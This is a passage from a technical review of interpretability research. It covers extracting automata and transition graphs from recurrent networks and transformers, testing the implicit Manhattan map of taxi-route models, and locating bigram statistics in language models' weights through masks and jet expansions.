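A recurrent network reads one token at a time and computes a new state vector from the old one and the token. It resembles an automaton, except that its state vector consists of real numbers and may never take exactly the same value twice. Early extraction methods therefore grouped nearby vectors.

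In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained networks with eight state neurons to classify strings of 0s and 1s. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Omlin and Giles divided this range into q equal intervals, splitting the space of state vectors into q^8 boxes. Starting from the network's initial vector, they fed in a 0 and a 1 separately and noted which boxes the network reached. Each new box became a state, and the search continued from the first vector to land in it. When the search found no new boxes, they merged equivalent states. In their worked example, with two neurons and q = 3, the search reached six of the nine boxes, and the resulting automaton rejected every string that contained 000.

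To choose q, Omlin and Giles started at 2 and increased it until they extracted an automaton that classified the whole training set correctly. For a target language with ten states and 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000, while the automata chosen this way misclassified 0.02%. The automata therefore represent the language more accurately than the networks do, but they don't completely describe the networks because they leave out the networks' errors. Omlin and Giles attribute those errors to the networks' internal states becoming less stable as strings get longer.

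The number of boxes grows too fast for larger networks. With 50 neurons and only two intervals each, there are about 10^15. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this method on their own networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

### Learning from counterexamples

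Weiss and colleagues made finer distinctions only where the extraction required them. They used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. A membership query asks whether the language contains a particular string, which the network can answer by classifying the string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and the teacher must supply a counterexample if it is not. Equivalence queries are harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check.

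To answer equivalence queries, they built a second, rough automaton by partitioning the network's state vectors into regions, starting with just one. They explored this automaton and the one L* proposed in parallel until they found a string on which the two disagreed, then ran that string through the network. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. If the rough one was wrong, they split one of its regions and restarted the comparison.

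For random ten-state languages over three letters, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, even at length 1,000. In a wider set of 54 networks, 36 of the extracted automata recognised exactly the language the network had been trained on.

The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise a simple email format, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction found this string in under two seconds. However, it never found a good automaton for the network. After about three minutes it produced one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

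In such a case, there may be no small automaton to find, or even no finite one. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that a network can generalise well on a language that a finite automaton recognises and still compute something that no finite automaton can.

### One round with probabilities

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extended the method to networks that predict the next token. Such a network may give slightly different probabilities after every context, so they treat two predictions as equal if no probability differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1.

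Suppose that a network trained on the even-odd source gives these probabilities (the figures are invented, and the end-of-sequence token is left out):

| Context | next a | next b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.81 | 0.19 | first state |
| a | 0.78 | 0.22 | matches the empty context |
| b | 0.33 | 0.67 | second state |
| ba | 0.29 | 0.71 | matches b |
| bb | 0.76 | 0.24 | matches the empty context |

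The algorithm starts with the empty context and extends it by each token. A context that matches no existing row becomes a new row, and the algorithm extends that one too. Here it stops with two rows. It then turns the rows into states and the matches into arrows, which gives the correct two-state graph.

The algorithm then makes an equivalence query by sampling sequences, up to 500 in the experiments, and comparing the network's predictions with the automaton's after every token. If the network gives a probability of 0.64 after "bbbbbb" and the automaton gives 0.81, the difference of 0.17 exceeds the tolerance. The algorithm then adds every prefix of that string to the table and starts another round.

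In later rounds, two contexts with matching next-token probabilities may still lead to different predictions after the same token is added to both. The algorithm then adds a longer continuation to the comparison, and the two contexts become separate states.

Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.30 matches 0.38, and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46. The algorithm therefore splits groups until every pair of contexts within a group matches and each token leads from a given group to only one other.

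The method recovered the exact graphs of three artificial languages, with nine, five and four states, in 15 to 73 seconds. In these languages, the state can depend on tokens arbitrarily far back. The predictions of n-gram models with up to five tokens of context did not match the networks' top predictions 12% to 19% of the time.

The ranking changed on larger tasks. The researchers tested ten languages from a sequence-prediction competition, including some from natural text, software and biology. On six, the automata had about 5,000 states and disagreed with the network's top prediction 30% to 65% of the time, compared with 8% to 44% for n-grams. On another language, a tolerance of 0.1 produced an automaton with a single state, which disagreed with the network 38% of the time. Lowering the tolerance to 0.05, along with two other thresholds, produced 152 states and reduced the disagreement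 to 9%. The number of states in an extracted graph therefore depends partly on the thresholds chosen for the extraction.

### Do transformers have states to extract?

A transformer does not have to summarise the past in a single vector, because attention can use any earlier position. The 2019 algorithm needs only a model's outputs, so it would run on a transformer, but Weiss and colleagues note that the analogy with an automaton does not hold for transformers.

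*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) treats the transformer as an automaton with continuous states and adapts the earlier method to it. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) criticises this approach for first training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, since the extracted states are then those of the imitation. It queries the transformer directly instead. (A Moore machine is an automaton with an output for each state.)

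*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses logs alone to predict a language-model agent's next step and whether it will fail. The predictions come from small automata, built by recording which step directly follows which. These automata summarise patterns in the agent's behaviour without identifying any state inside the model.

Looking for states in the activations has its own pitfalls. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four states. In a hidden Markov model, each state produces a token and then changes at random, so even the full sequence may leave the state uncertain. X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched these to the true states, and counted the moves between clusters. The table shows the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities, where lower is better:

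| How well tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, a network with random weights gives nearly as good a transition table as the trained network, so the table is little evidence of learning. The tokens nearly determine the state, so any network that preserves the token information will produce suitable clusters. Training made a clear difference only in the second row.

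The networks in the third row may not have four clusters to find, even though they also predicted within about 0.02 nats of the best possible loss. Even the best possible predictor can only track how probable each state is, and those probabilities vary continuously. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that the states of language models are continuous and spread out.

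### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a much larger automaton. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on routes through it. Each sequence starts with the origin and destination, then lists the turns as compass directions, such as N or SW. No later token gives the current intersection, so the model has to infer it from the moves. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination, and there are about 21 million combinations of the two.

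One model was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. In all three, the top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. Between new pairs of intersections, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

However, legal turns are weak evidence of a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which each column holds 1,000 discs. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

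They therefore tested longer continuations. For the compression test, they took two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, sampled 30 continuations after one route, and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The model accepted a continuation if it gave every token a probability above 0.01, and a pair failed if any continuation was rejected. The model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50, where a perfect map would score 1. Lowering the cutoff to 0.0001 raised the random-walk model's score to 0.79, and the model still told different states apart almost perfectly.

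To draw the map implied by a model, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm used the real street wherever a turn was legal. For an illegal turn, it added a street in the stated direction, leading to whichever nearby intersection allowed the longest legal continuation. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes did not look like occasional random errors.

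Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

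Shortest-path routes average about 39 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of them. About a third failed, which suggests that the shortest-path model rarely recovered from even one detour. The random-walk model was far more robust, although its share of valid routes fell to 0.51 when the researchers forced the turn to which it gave the lowest probability 75% of the time.

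### A wrong map or a lost taxi

The reconstruction algorithm draws every illegal turn as a false street. But a driver with a perfect map may also try to turn where there is no street if they mistake one corner for another. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this kind of error caused the random-walk model's illegal turns, and that its map is largely correct.

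They examined the same trained model. To get a vector for each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the overall average. Comparing new activations with these vectors identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

That shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, they subtracted the current intersection's vector during a ride and added that of another intersection next to the destination. If it does, its next move should be the one that reaches the destination from the new intersection. The model made that move in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

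They recovered the streets in a similar way. They inserted an intersection's vector, fed in a direction, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This gives a transition graph over hidden states, read from activations. Their description, "highly faithful", seems a little strong when the top-ranked intersection was wrong for almost a quarter of the streets. But the vectors also encode which directions are legal, and the full set of legal directions was correct for 99.4% of intersections.

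Most of the errors came from situations that were rare in training. The typical distance to the destination was 32 moves in the map test, but 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination made up 5.4% of the test and 0.1% of training, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. In these states, the signal for the current intersection weakens, which lets other intersections interfere. They can interfere because the model stores intersection vectors in superposition: thousands of vectors share a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap.

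Most mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up by Vafa and others, had already found signs of this grouping in models' behaviour by fitting them to small artificial datasets and studying how they extrapolated. But overlap doesn't explain the 29% of illegal rides in which the position signal was so weak that the strongest wrong intersection had almost nothing in common with the right one.

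When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position vector after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of the position is therefore one cause of the failures, but much of the shortfall in detour success and compression remained.

These results also change how to interpret a failed compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes inspected, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. In those 94 pairs, the model represented the shared intersection correctly but then made errors on the difficult continuation.

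Behaviour alone could not have distinguished these explanations, since a false street and a mistaken position can produce the same illegal turn. The internal map is also a poor guide to how often the model fails. A smaller model trained on random walks scored worse on one test of the streets, 82% against 89%, but stayed on real streets in 96.7% of rides and succeeded with detours 77.5% of the time. The internal method also required Manhattan's map in advance, because the researchers had to know the taxi's position to compute the averages, whereas L* needs no such labels. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who used edge tables, neither group read the map from the weights alone.

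The dispute concerns only the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections, and their street test succeeded for 24% and 12% of the streets. The original conclusion still holds for those models, even though they find excellent routes when nothing interferes.

Changing the training objective can help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the shortest-path data when the model also learns to predict several tokens ahead. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train the model so that its final vector at each position, together with the next token, predicts the vector at the next position. They prove that if the model does both this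 and next-token prediction perfectly, each vector contains everything about the past that matters for the future, as an automaton's state does. When Beckmann and colleagues tested a model of this kind on random walks, the score on their street test rose from 82% to 95%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

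## Pretrained language models: locating token-pair statistics

A recovered graph of Manhattan can be checked against a street map. For text, anyone with the training corpus can instead count its bigrams and look for those counts in the model. The outputs of a fully trained language model only loosely resemble bigram probabilities, so the question is whether the weights still contain these statistics and, if so, where.

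### The first steps of training

Early in training, the weights contain little except token-pair statistics. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights of a transformer with attention but no MLPs. The model also has no embedding matrix. Each token gets its own dimension, so the output, value and query-key matrices are all V × V tables that one can read cell by cell.

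All the weights start at or near zero, so the model begins by giving every token the probability 1/V. In the model with no layers, the gradient for a cell was f_i × (p_ij − q_ij), and the output matrix here has the same gradient on the first step. Substituting 1/V for p_ij gives its value after one step with learning rate η:

```
output weight (i → j) = η × f_i × (q_ij − 1/V)
```

Each of the next few steps adds almost the same amount again. The result ranks the successors within each row correctly, but its values are not log-probabilities, and the values in the rows for rare tokens are small.

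The other matrices start later. A value matrix receives no gradient while the output matrix is zero, because the gradient has to pass back through it, and a query-key matrix receives none until both of the others have grown. Two more statistics then come in. The context mapping records how often one token occurs anywhere before another: in a corpus of simple children's stories, "fish" has high values for "pond", "lake" and "boat". The interchangeability mapping records how similar two tokens are in what tends to come directly before them, so it links "they" with "she", "he" and "it". This table shows which statistics make up the main term of each formula, and the factor that multiplies them after five steps with a learning rate of 0.005:

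| Weights | Statistics | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | bigram | 0.025 |
| Value matrices | context, bigram | 0.00025 |
| Query-key matrices | context, interchangeability | 0.00000002 |

This order fits what Michaelov and colleagues saw in models' outputs, which came to resemble bigram probabilities before those of longer sequences.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on the stories, with contexts of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Their proof covers only about the first five steps in this setting, but the formulas stayed accurate for far longer. Over 100 passes through the data, about 3,200 steps, the cosine similarity between each learned matrix and its formula never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

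Im and colleagues then removed the part of each matrix in this second model that lies along its formula, one matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the 3,000 words. Removing it from a single value matrix raised the loss to between 6.2 and 6.5, and removing it from a query-key matrix raised it to 5.36 at most. The output matrix result overstates the importance of bigrams, because everything the attention layers contribute also passes through that matrix.

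A real language model has no V × V matrix to read, so Im and colleagues compared Pythia-1.4B with the formulas indirectly. They fed in each token by itself and, layer by layer, compared the resulting similarities between tokens with those the formulas imply. Early in training, the two sets of similarities agreed closely almost everywhere except in the first layer's attention. The agreement later weakened, starting in the early layers. They tested only the formulas for the value and query-key matrices and did not look for the bigram table itself, so their results do not show where that table ends up.

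### Training a mask over frozen weights

Chang and Bergen asked more specifically whether Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to about a billion parameters contain a small subset of weights that predicts bigrams when all the other weights are set to zero.

Their method freezes the model and gives each weight one trainable number, m. A sigmoid function turns m into a mask value between 0 and 1, and the masked model multiplies the weight by that value. The embeddings, the unembeddings and the layer normalisation have no mask and stay as they are. Training adjusts only the mask, to minimise this loss:

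```
loss = cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's prediction)
       + λ × average mask value
```

The first term rewards the masked model for reproducing bigram probabilities on ordinary web text. The second term penalises every weight the mask keeps, so a larger λ gives a sparser mask.

All mask values start at 0.5, and the method gradually forces them toward 0 or 1 by making the sigmoid steeper at every step. For example, if m stays at 0.05 for some weight, its mask value is 0.51 at the original steepness and 0.999 after 5,000 steps. Chang and Bergen trained the masks for 5,000 to 10,000 steps, until almost no values were left between 0 and 1 and they could round the rest. The model's weights stay frozen, so a mask can only keep or drop them.

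For each model, Chang and Bergen picked the sparsest mask that had not yet lost much accuracy. The table gives the correlations with bigram surprisals for these masks and for the best mask of any size:

| Model | Full model | Best mask | Sparse mask | Weights in the sparse mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
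| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

The best masks exceeded 0.95 in every model tested. For both Pythia models in the table they came from training without a penalty, which typically kept about half of the weights because nothing pushed out the irrelevant ones. As the number of kept weights grew, the correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million, whatever the size of the model. (That figure leaves out the embeddings and unembeddings, which in Pythia 1B hold about 200 million numbers.)

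As expected, the sparse subnetworks generate text in which most adjacent token pairs are plausible but the whole is nonsense. For example, Pythia 1B's subnetwork generated the phrase "the best way to see the best way to the same time".

### The first MLP

The first MLP contained more of the kept weights than any other part of the network at every stage of training. In the finished Pythia 1B, the MLPs together had 82% of the kept weights and attention had 18%. A third of the attention share was in the query and key matrices, which is odd because the prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens. Chang and Bergen suggest that some attention weights may be needed to keep the subnetwork's activations consistent with those of the full model.

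The concentration in the first MLP fits a change they measured in the residual stream. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its activations back to the token embeddings and another from its activations forward to the final layer's output, then measured the typical angle by which each map rotates a vector. Across the first layer of GPT-2 large, the angle to the embeddings rose from 0 to 56 degrees, and the angle to the output fell from 71 to 46 degrees. The largest single step from representing the current token toward predicting the next one therefore happens in the first layer. The bigram subnetworks produced a similar rotation, while random subsets of the same size mostly did not.

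Chang and Bergen also trained masks on checkpoints from different stages of training. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks best reproduced bigram predictions around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's outputs had been closest to them. A subnetwork of half a million weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at that point, and one of the same size reached 0.919 at the end of training, at step 143,000. The model thus keeps learning bigrams after its outputs have begun to move away from them, and the statistics later become harder to extract but do not disappear. Chang and Bergen guess that training partly reuses the same weights for subtler predictions.

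Removing the bigram subnetwork severely damaged the full model. Pythia 1B and GPT-2 large could then only repeat a single token, such as a line break. Removing the same number of random weights, spread over the same parts of the network, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained a second kind of mask to preserve the full model's own predictions with as few weights as possible. Removing the weights this mask kept was about as harmful as removing the bigram subnetwork. In Pythia 1B, the second mask kept 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15 times the share expected by chance.

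The damage is larger than one would expect if the subnetwork stored only bigrams. A model that had lost only its bigram statistics should still be able to use the rest of the context, at least in part. The rest of the network evidently depends on these weights for something else, possibly the shift from representing the current token to predicting the next one. The random subsets are also a fairly weak control, because they match the subnetwork in size and location but not in weight magnitude.

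### Good masks in random networks

Chang and Bergen report a result in their appendix that makes all this harder to interpret. They replaced every trained weight with a random one, except for the embeddings and unembeddings, and trained a mask as before:

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over the trained layers | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Mask over random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
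| Mask over random layers, random embeddings | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings with a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

In the Pythia models, random layers gave correlations as high as trained ones, so a high correlation can't show that training stored bigrams in the layers.

This is possible because a mask can itself store information. For example, if a connection needs a total weight of 0.7 and the available random weights are 0.3, −0.2, 0.9 and −0.5, keeping only the second and third gives 0.7. Training a mask is therefore a way of training a network in which each weight can only be kept or removed. Pythia 1B has 805 million weights, so a mask over them can encode up to 805 million bits, about 100 megabytes. Even the sparse mask, which picks 1.4 million of them, can encode about 15 million bits.

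Chang and Bergen concede that their method might be too strong a probe. They argue that the subnetworks are not arbitrary because removing them severely degrades the model, and because the subnetworks overlap with the weights that best preserve its predictions and recreate the turn in the first layer. They add that the layers contribute something, since the embeddings alone give much lower correlations. They do not claim that a trained model makes a hidden bigram prediction in its early layers and then refines it.

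I find the ablation the most convincing part of this reply, because the flexibility of the mask doesn't explain why the full model should collapse without the chosen weights. The overlap is weaker evidence, because very sparse masks trained to imitate the full model ended up closer to bigram predictions than to the model itself. Both kinds of mask therefore learned to reproduce some of the same predictions. A *sparse* mask over random layers with trained embeddings would be a more informative comparison, since the figures in the table all come from masks trained without a sparsity penalty. If 0.17% of a random Pythia 1B could also reach 0.959, there would be little support for the claim that the trained layers hold the bigram table.

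The correlations also need a baseline. One can split the log-probability of a token given its predecessor into two parts:

```
ln p(next | current) = ln p(next) + PMI(next, current)
```

The first part is the token's overall frequency. The second, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more likely the current token makes it, and only this part concerns the transition. In Shannon's source, the value for A after C is ln 0.5 = −0.69, the sum of ln(1/3) = −1.10 and a PMI of 0.41. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tried to predict such quantities from the activations of two language models and found that overall frequency was the easiest to recover, while PMI was much harder than the full bigram value. A model that had learned only word frequencies might therefore score quite well on a bigram correlation, though Chang and Bergen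 don't report how well.

The last row of the table may be the most useful for recovering a transition table. In Pythia 1B, the direct path from embedding to unembedding gives a correlation of 0.628, but fitting a single matrix between the two raises it to 0.936. Most of the bigram information in that model therefore seems to be in the embeddings and unembeddings, with one linear map needed to align them. The transition table would then be a product of three matrices, as in Liu's walks around a circle. However, the smaller Pythia model reached only 0.615 with a fitted matrix. Finding the matrix also still requires the corpus counts, because it was fitted to the bigram subnetwork's activations.

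### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Masks and fitted maps can only locate transitions that someone has already counted. Other methods read the weights without any text.

For a model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could multiply a head's matrices by the embedding and unembedding to get a table over tokens. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues did the same for heads deep inside GPT-2, and for each MLP neuron's input and output weight vectors. A head in layer 20 reads a residual stream that 19 layers have already added to, so its table is meaningful only if the stream still uses the same coordinates as the embeddings. Dar and colleagues assume that it does, and leave out biases and layer normalisation.

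They picked a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads by hand and printed the 50 strongest token pairs for each. Many of the pairs were related by word parts, gender, geography or topic. For MLP neurons, they compared the 100 tokens closest to the input vector with the 100 closest to the output vector. The two lists shared at least 15 tokens in only about 5% of neurons, and the neurons printed as examples come from that 5%.

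A more systematic test compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. After projection onto the vocabulary, the weights of each layer in one model tended to match those of the same layer in the other, while without projection the matches looked random. The projection must therefore capture something that both models learned. However, it doesn't trace a token through an MLP, because it is applied separately to the matrices before and after the nonlinear function.

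### Splitting a network into paths

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to pass tokens through the MLPs as well. This is hard because each layer applies a nonlinear function f to a sum of everything before it, and f(x₁ + x₂) is generally not equal to f(x₁) + f(x₂).

Chen and colleagues use jets. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a chosen number of terms and treated as a function. A jet of order 0 keeps only the value of f at a base point, and a jet of order 1 adds the slope there. They rewrite f(x₁ + x₂) as a weighted average of two jets, one based at x₁ and the other at x₂, plus a remainder that holds the approximation error.

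Suppose f sets negative numbers to zero, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1. The true value is f(x₁ + x₂) = f(2) = 2. The jets of order 0 are f(3) = 3 and f(−1) = 0, so with equal weights the average is 1.5 and the remainder is 0.5. The jet of order 1 at x₁ is 3 + 1 × (−1) = 2, so giving it all the weight leaves no remainder. For this function, some choice of weights nearly always makes order 1 exact, but the choice depends on the input.

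Now take a network with two blocks, where a block is an attention layer or an MLP. The second block receives the embedding x plus the output of the first. With order 0 and equal weights:

```
block2( x + block1(x) )  ≈  ½ block2(x) + ½ block2( block1(x) )
```

Treating the final normalisation in the same way gives four separate paths from input to output: one that skips both blocks, one through block 1 only, one through block 2 only, and one through both. A model with L blocks has 2^L paths.

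Paths that avoid attention depend on the current token alone, so each of them defines a bigram table. Chen and colleagues used two kinds, with order 0 and equal weights:

```
direct path:          normalise( W_E[i] ) × W_U
path through MLP l:   normalise( MLP_l( W_E[i] ) ) × W_U
```

They computed these scores for every token i in the vocabulary using only matrix multiplications and the MLP's own function, with no input text. Softmax then turns each row into probabilities. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 32 MLPs, so this gives 33 tables of 32,000 × 32,000 scores, one for each MLP and one for the path that skips them all. The tables leave out the more than four billion paths through two or more MLPs.

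The MLP formula is close to the recipe that Wang and colleagues used on path-finding models, and it has the same weakness in a deep model. In the GPT-2 large measurements above, a typical activation after the first layer is already 56 degrees from its embedding, so the formula gives every later MLP a kind of vector that that MLP never receives when the model runs.

### Bigram scores through training

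Chen and colleagues applied the method to published checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, spanning 555,000 training steps. At the start, the highest-scoring pairs were meaningless, such as "ICU" followed by "irling". By about step 200,000, the top ten had largely settled and included ordinary pairs such as "at least".

Scores for individual pairs changed in different ways during training. The score for "at least" rose very high early on and then fell, perhaps because the model later learned the many other words that can follow "at". The score for "amp" after "&", a fixed sequence in HTML, rose gradually and then levelled off. The score for "make sure", where both words have many other partners, was still rising at the end.

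Chen and colleagues also took the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs at the final step and plotted what share of them were already in the top 1,000 at each earlier step. This share kept rising steadily after step 50,000, although the training loss had almost stopped falling. They propose using such curves to monitor training when the loss is no longer very informative. However, the curve must reach 100% because it compares the model with its own final state. It shows that the tables were still changing, but not whether they were improving.

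A second curve is better evidence. It shows the sum of the probabilities that the direct path gives to the top 1,000 pairs, with each pair weighted by how common its first token is in the training data. This sum also grew during training, so the scores were moving toward pairs that matter in real text.

### Llama-2 before and after chat training

Researchers can also use the tables to compare two versions of a model without running either on text. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the earlier paper, lists every fiftieth pair among the top 1,000 for Llama-2-7B and for two versions of it trained further on program code. Many of the pairs complete a word that the tokenizer split, such as "system" and "atically". The list for the Python version also includes "**" followed by "kwargs", a common expression in Python.

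Their most striking comparison concerns toxic language. They took a list of toxic token pairs and added up the probability of the second token given the first. They did this for Llama-2-7B and for its chat version, which further training with human feedback had made less offensive, and set the totals beside ordinary tests:

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark | 21.25 | 0.0 |
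| Toxic continuations, no added context | 38% | 23% |
| … with very mild added context | 49% | 35% |
| … with medium added context | 64% | 64% |
| … with hard added context | 88% | 84% |
| Total probability of toxic bigrams | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |

The total fell by only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that chat training hid toxic associations without erasing them.

The middle rows of the table support this well. With enough provocation, the chat model produced toxic text nearly as often as the original. The bigram totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because there is nothing to compare the 2% with. If chat training changes the bigram tables very little in general, the total for a list of kitchen words would also change very little. Chen and colleagues give no figure for neutral pairs or for a model that had lost its toxic associations. The total also counts every first token equally,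 however rare, and depends on how many pairs are on the list.

### How much the paths leave out

The paths and the remainder add up to the full model exactly, because the remainder is defined as whatever the paths miss. The method does not limit the remainder's size. In the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues say that it can be large for bigram tables, and they expect it to be, since a language model does far more than predict from the current token. They argue that a path can still be worth reading when it explains only a small part of the behaviour, much as a few frequencies can reveal something about a sound.

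That is a reasonable defence of the bigram tables as a description of one piece of the network, but it does not show that the piece matters to the predictions or that its scores still hold once the other paths are added. For example, a path might give "at least" a high score that the other paths cancel.

The cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 1 that the papers report between expansions and real outputs don't apply to the bigram tables. They come from a different use of the method, which expands only the last step of the network on particular sentences and can adjust the weights of the jets to fit each one. Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of agreement here. In one example with GPT-2, the expansion had a similarity of 1.000 with the model's logits, yet the two agreed on the most likely next token at only one of eight positions. This is probably because all the logits share a large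 constant, which may also have inflated the figures for the path-finding models.

Chang and Bergen's figures independently check one of the tables. Their "trained embeddings alone" condition sets every layer to zero, which leaves only the direct path. In the three models they tested, its correlation with the corpus bigrams was between 0.31 and 0.68. Chen and colleagues tracked bigrams in different models, but the figures are a reason for caution about treating direct-path scores as a model's knowledge of bigrams.

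The 2024 paper also leaves out positional embeddings. This doesn't affect the bigram tables of OLMo and Llama, because these models use position only inside attention, which the bigram paths skip. It does affect the three-token patterns that Chen and colleagues extract from paths through a single attention head. Without positions, a table of these patterns has the same entry whether "into" and "account" are adjacent or ten tokens apart. The position terms that Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2's first layer show that a head can depend strongly on distance.

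To test whether the tables identify what a component does, Chen and colleagues removed components and measured how far the logit of a predicted token fell. Removing MLPs had large effects, with drops of between 0.58 and 14.61. For example, two different MLPs in Llama-2-7B seemed to add "-ing" to words, and removing either one lowered the logit of "-ing" by more than 9. For four heads in the first layer of OLMo-7B, the effects were much smaller:

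| Pattern attributed to the head | Example | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| mathematical text | Lemma, let, s | −0.1570 |
| dates | 20, 23, - | −0.0093 |
| "for … purposes" | for, use, purposes | −0.0019 |
| "into account …" | into, account, possible | −0.0001 |

If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.1570 lowers the odds of the token by about 15%, and a change of −0.0001 lowers them by about 0.01%. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the logits fell in every case. They explain the small drops by saying that several components may do the same job, and that their three-token tables ignore all paths through MLPs. Both explanations are plausible, but a drop of 0.0001 is equally compatible with a head that has nothing to do with the phrase. The paper gives no figures for removing unrelated heads, which would show how large a drop to expect by chance.

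Even the large effects of the MLPs are hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues report only the change in the predicted token's logit. Removing a component can shift all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the predicted token's logit and those of its competitors would have been more informative. Researchers who split a small language model into parameter components have since used much stricter ablation tests.

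## A tiny language model with every connection written out

The bigram tables that Chen and colleagues computed covered only a few of the paths through each model, but in a small enough model, one can write out all of them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at the AI company Anthropic did this for a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then measured what individual connections contribute to its predictions. They found that some of the strongest connections contribute nothing or make the predictions worse, and they attribute this to superposition.

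### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is French" or "the current token is IN". If each feature needed its own dimension, a model with 256 dimensions could represent only 256 features. Superposition means storing more features than the model has dimensions, in directions that are only roughly at right angles.

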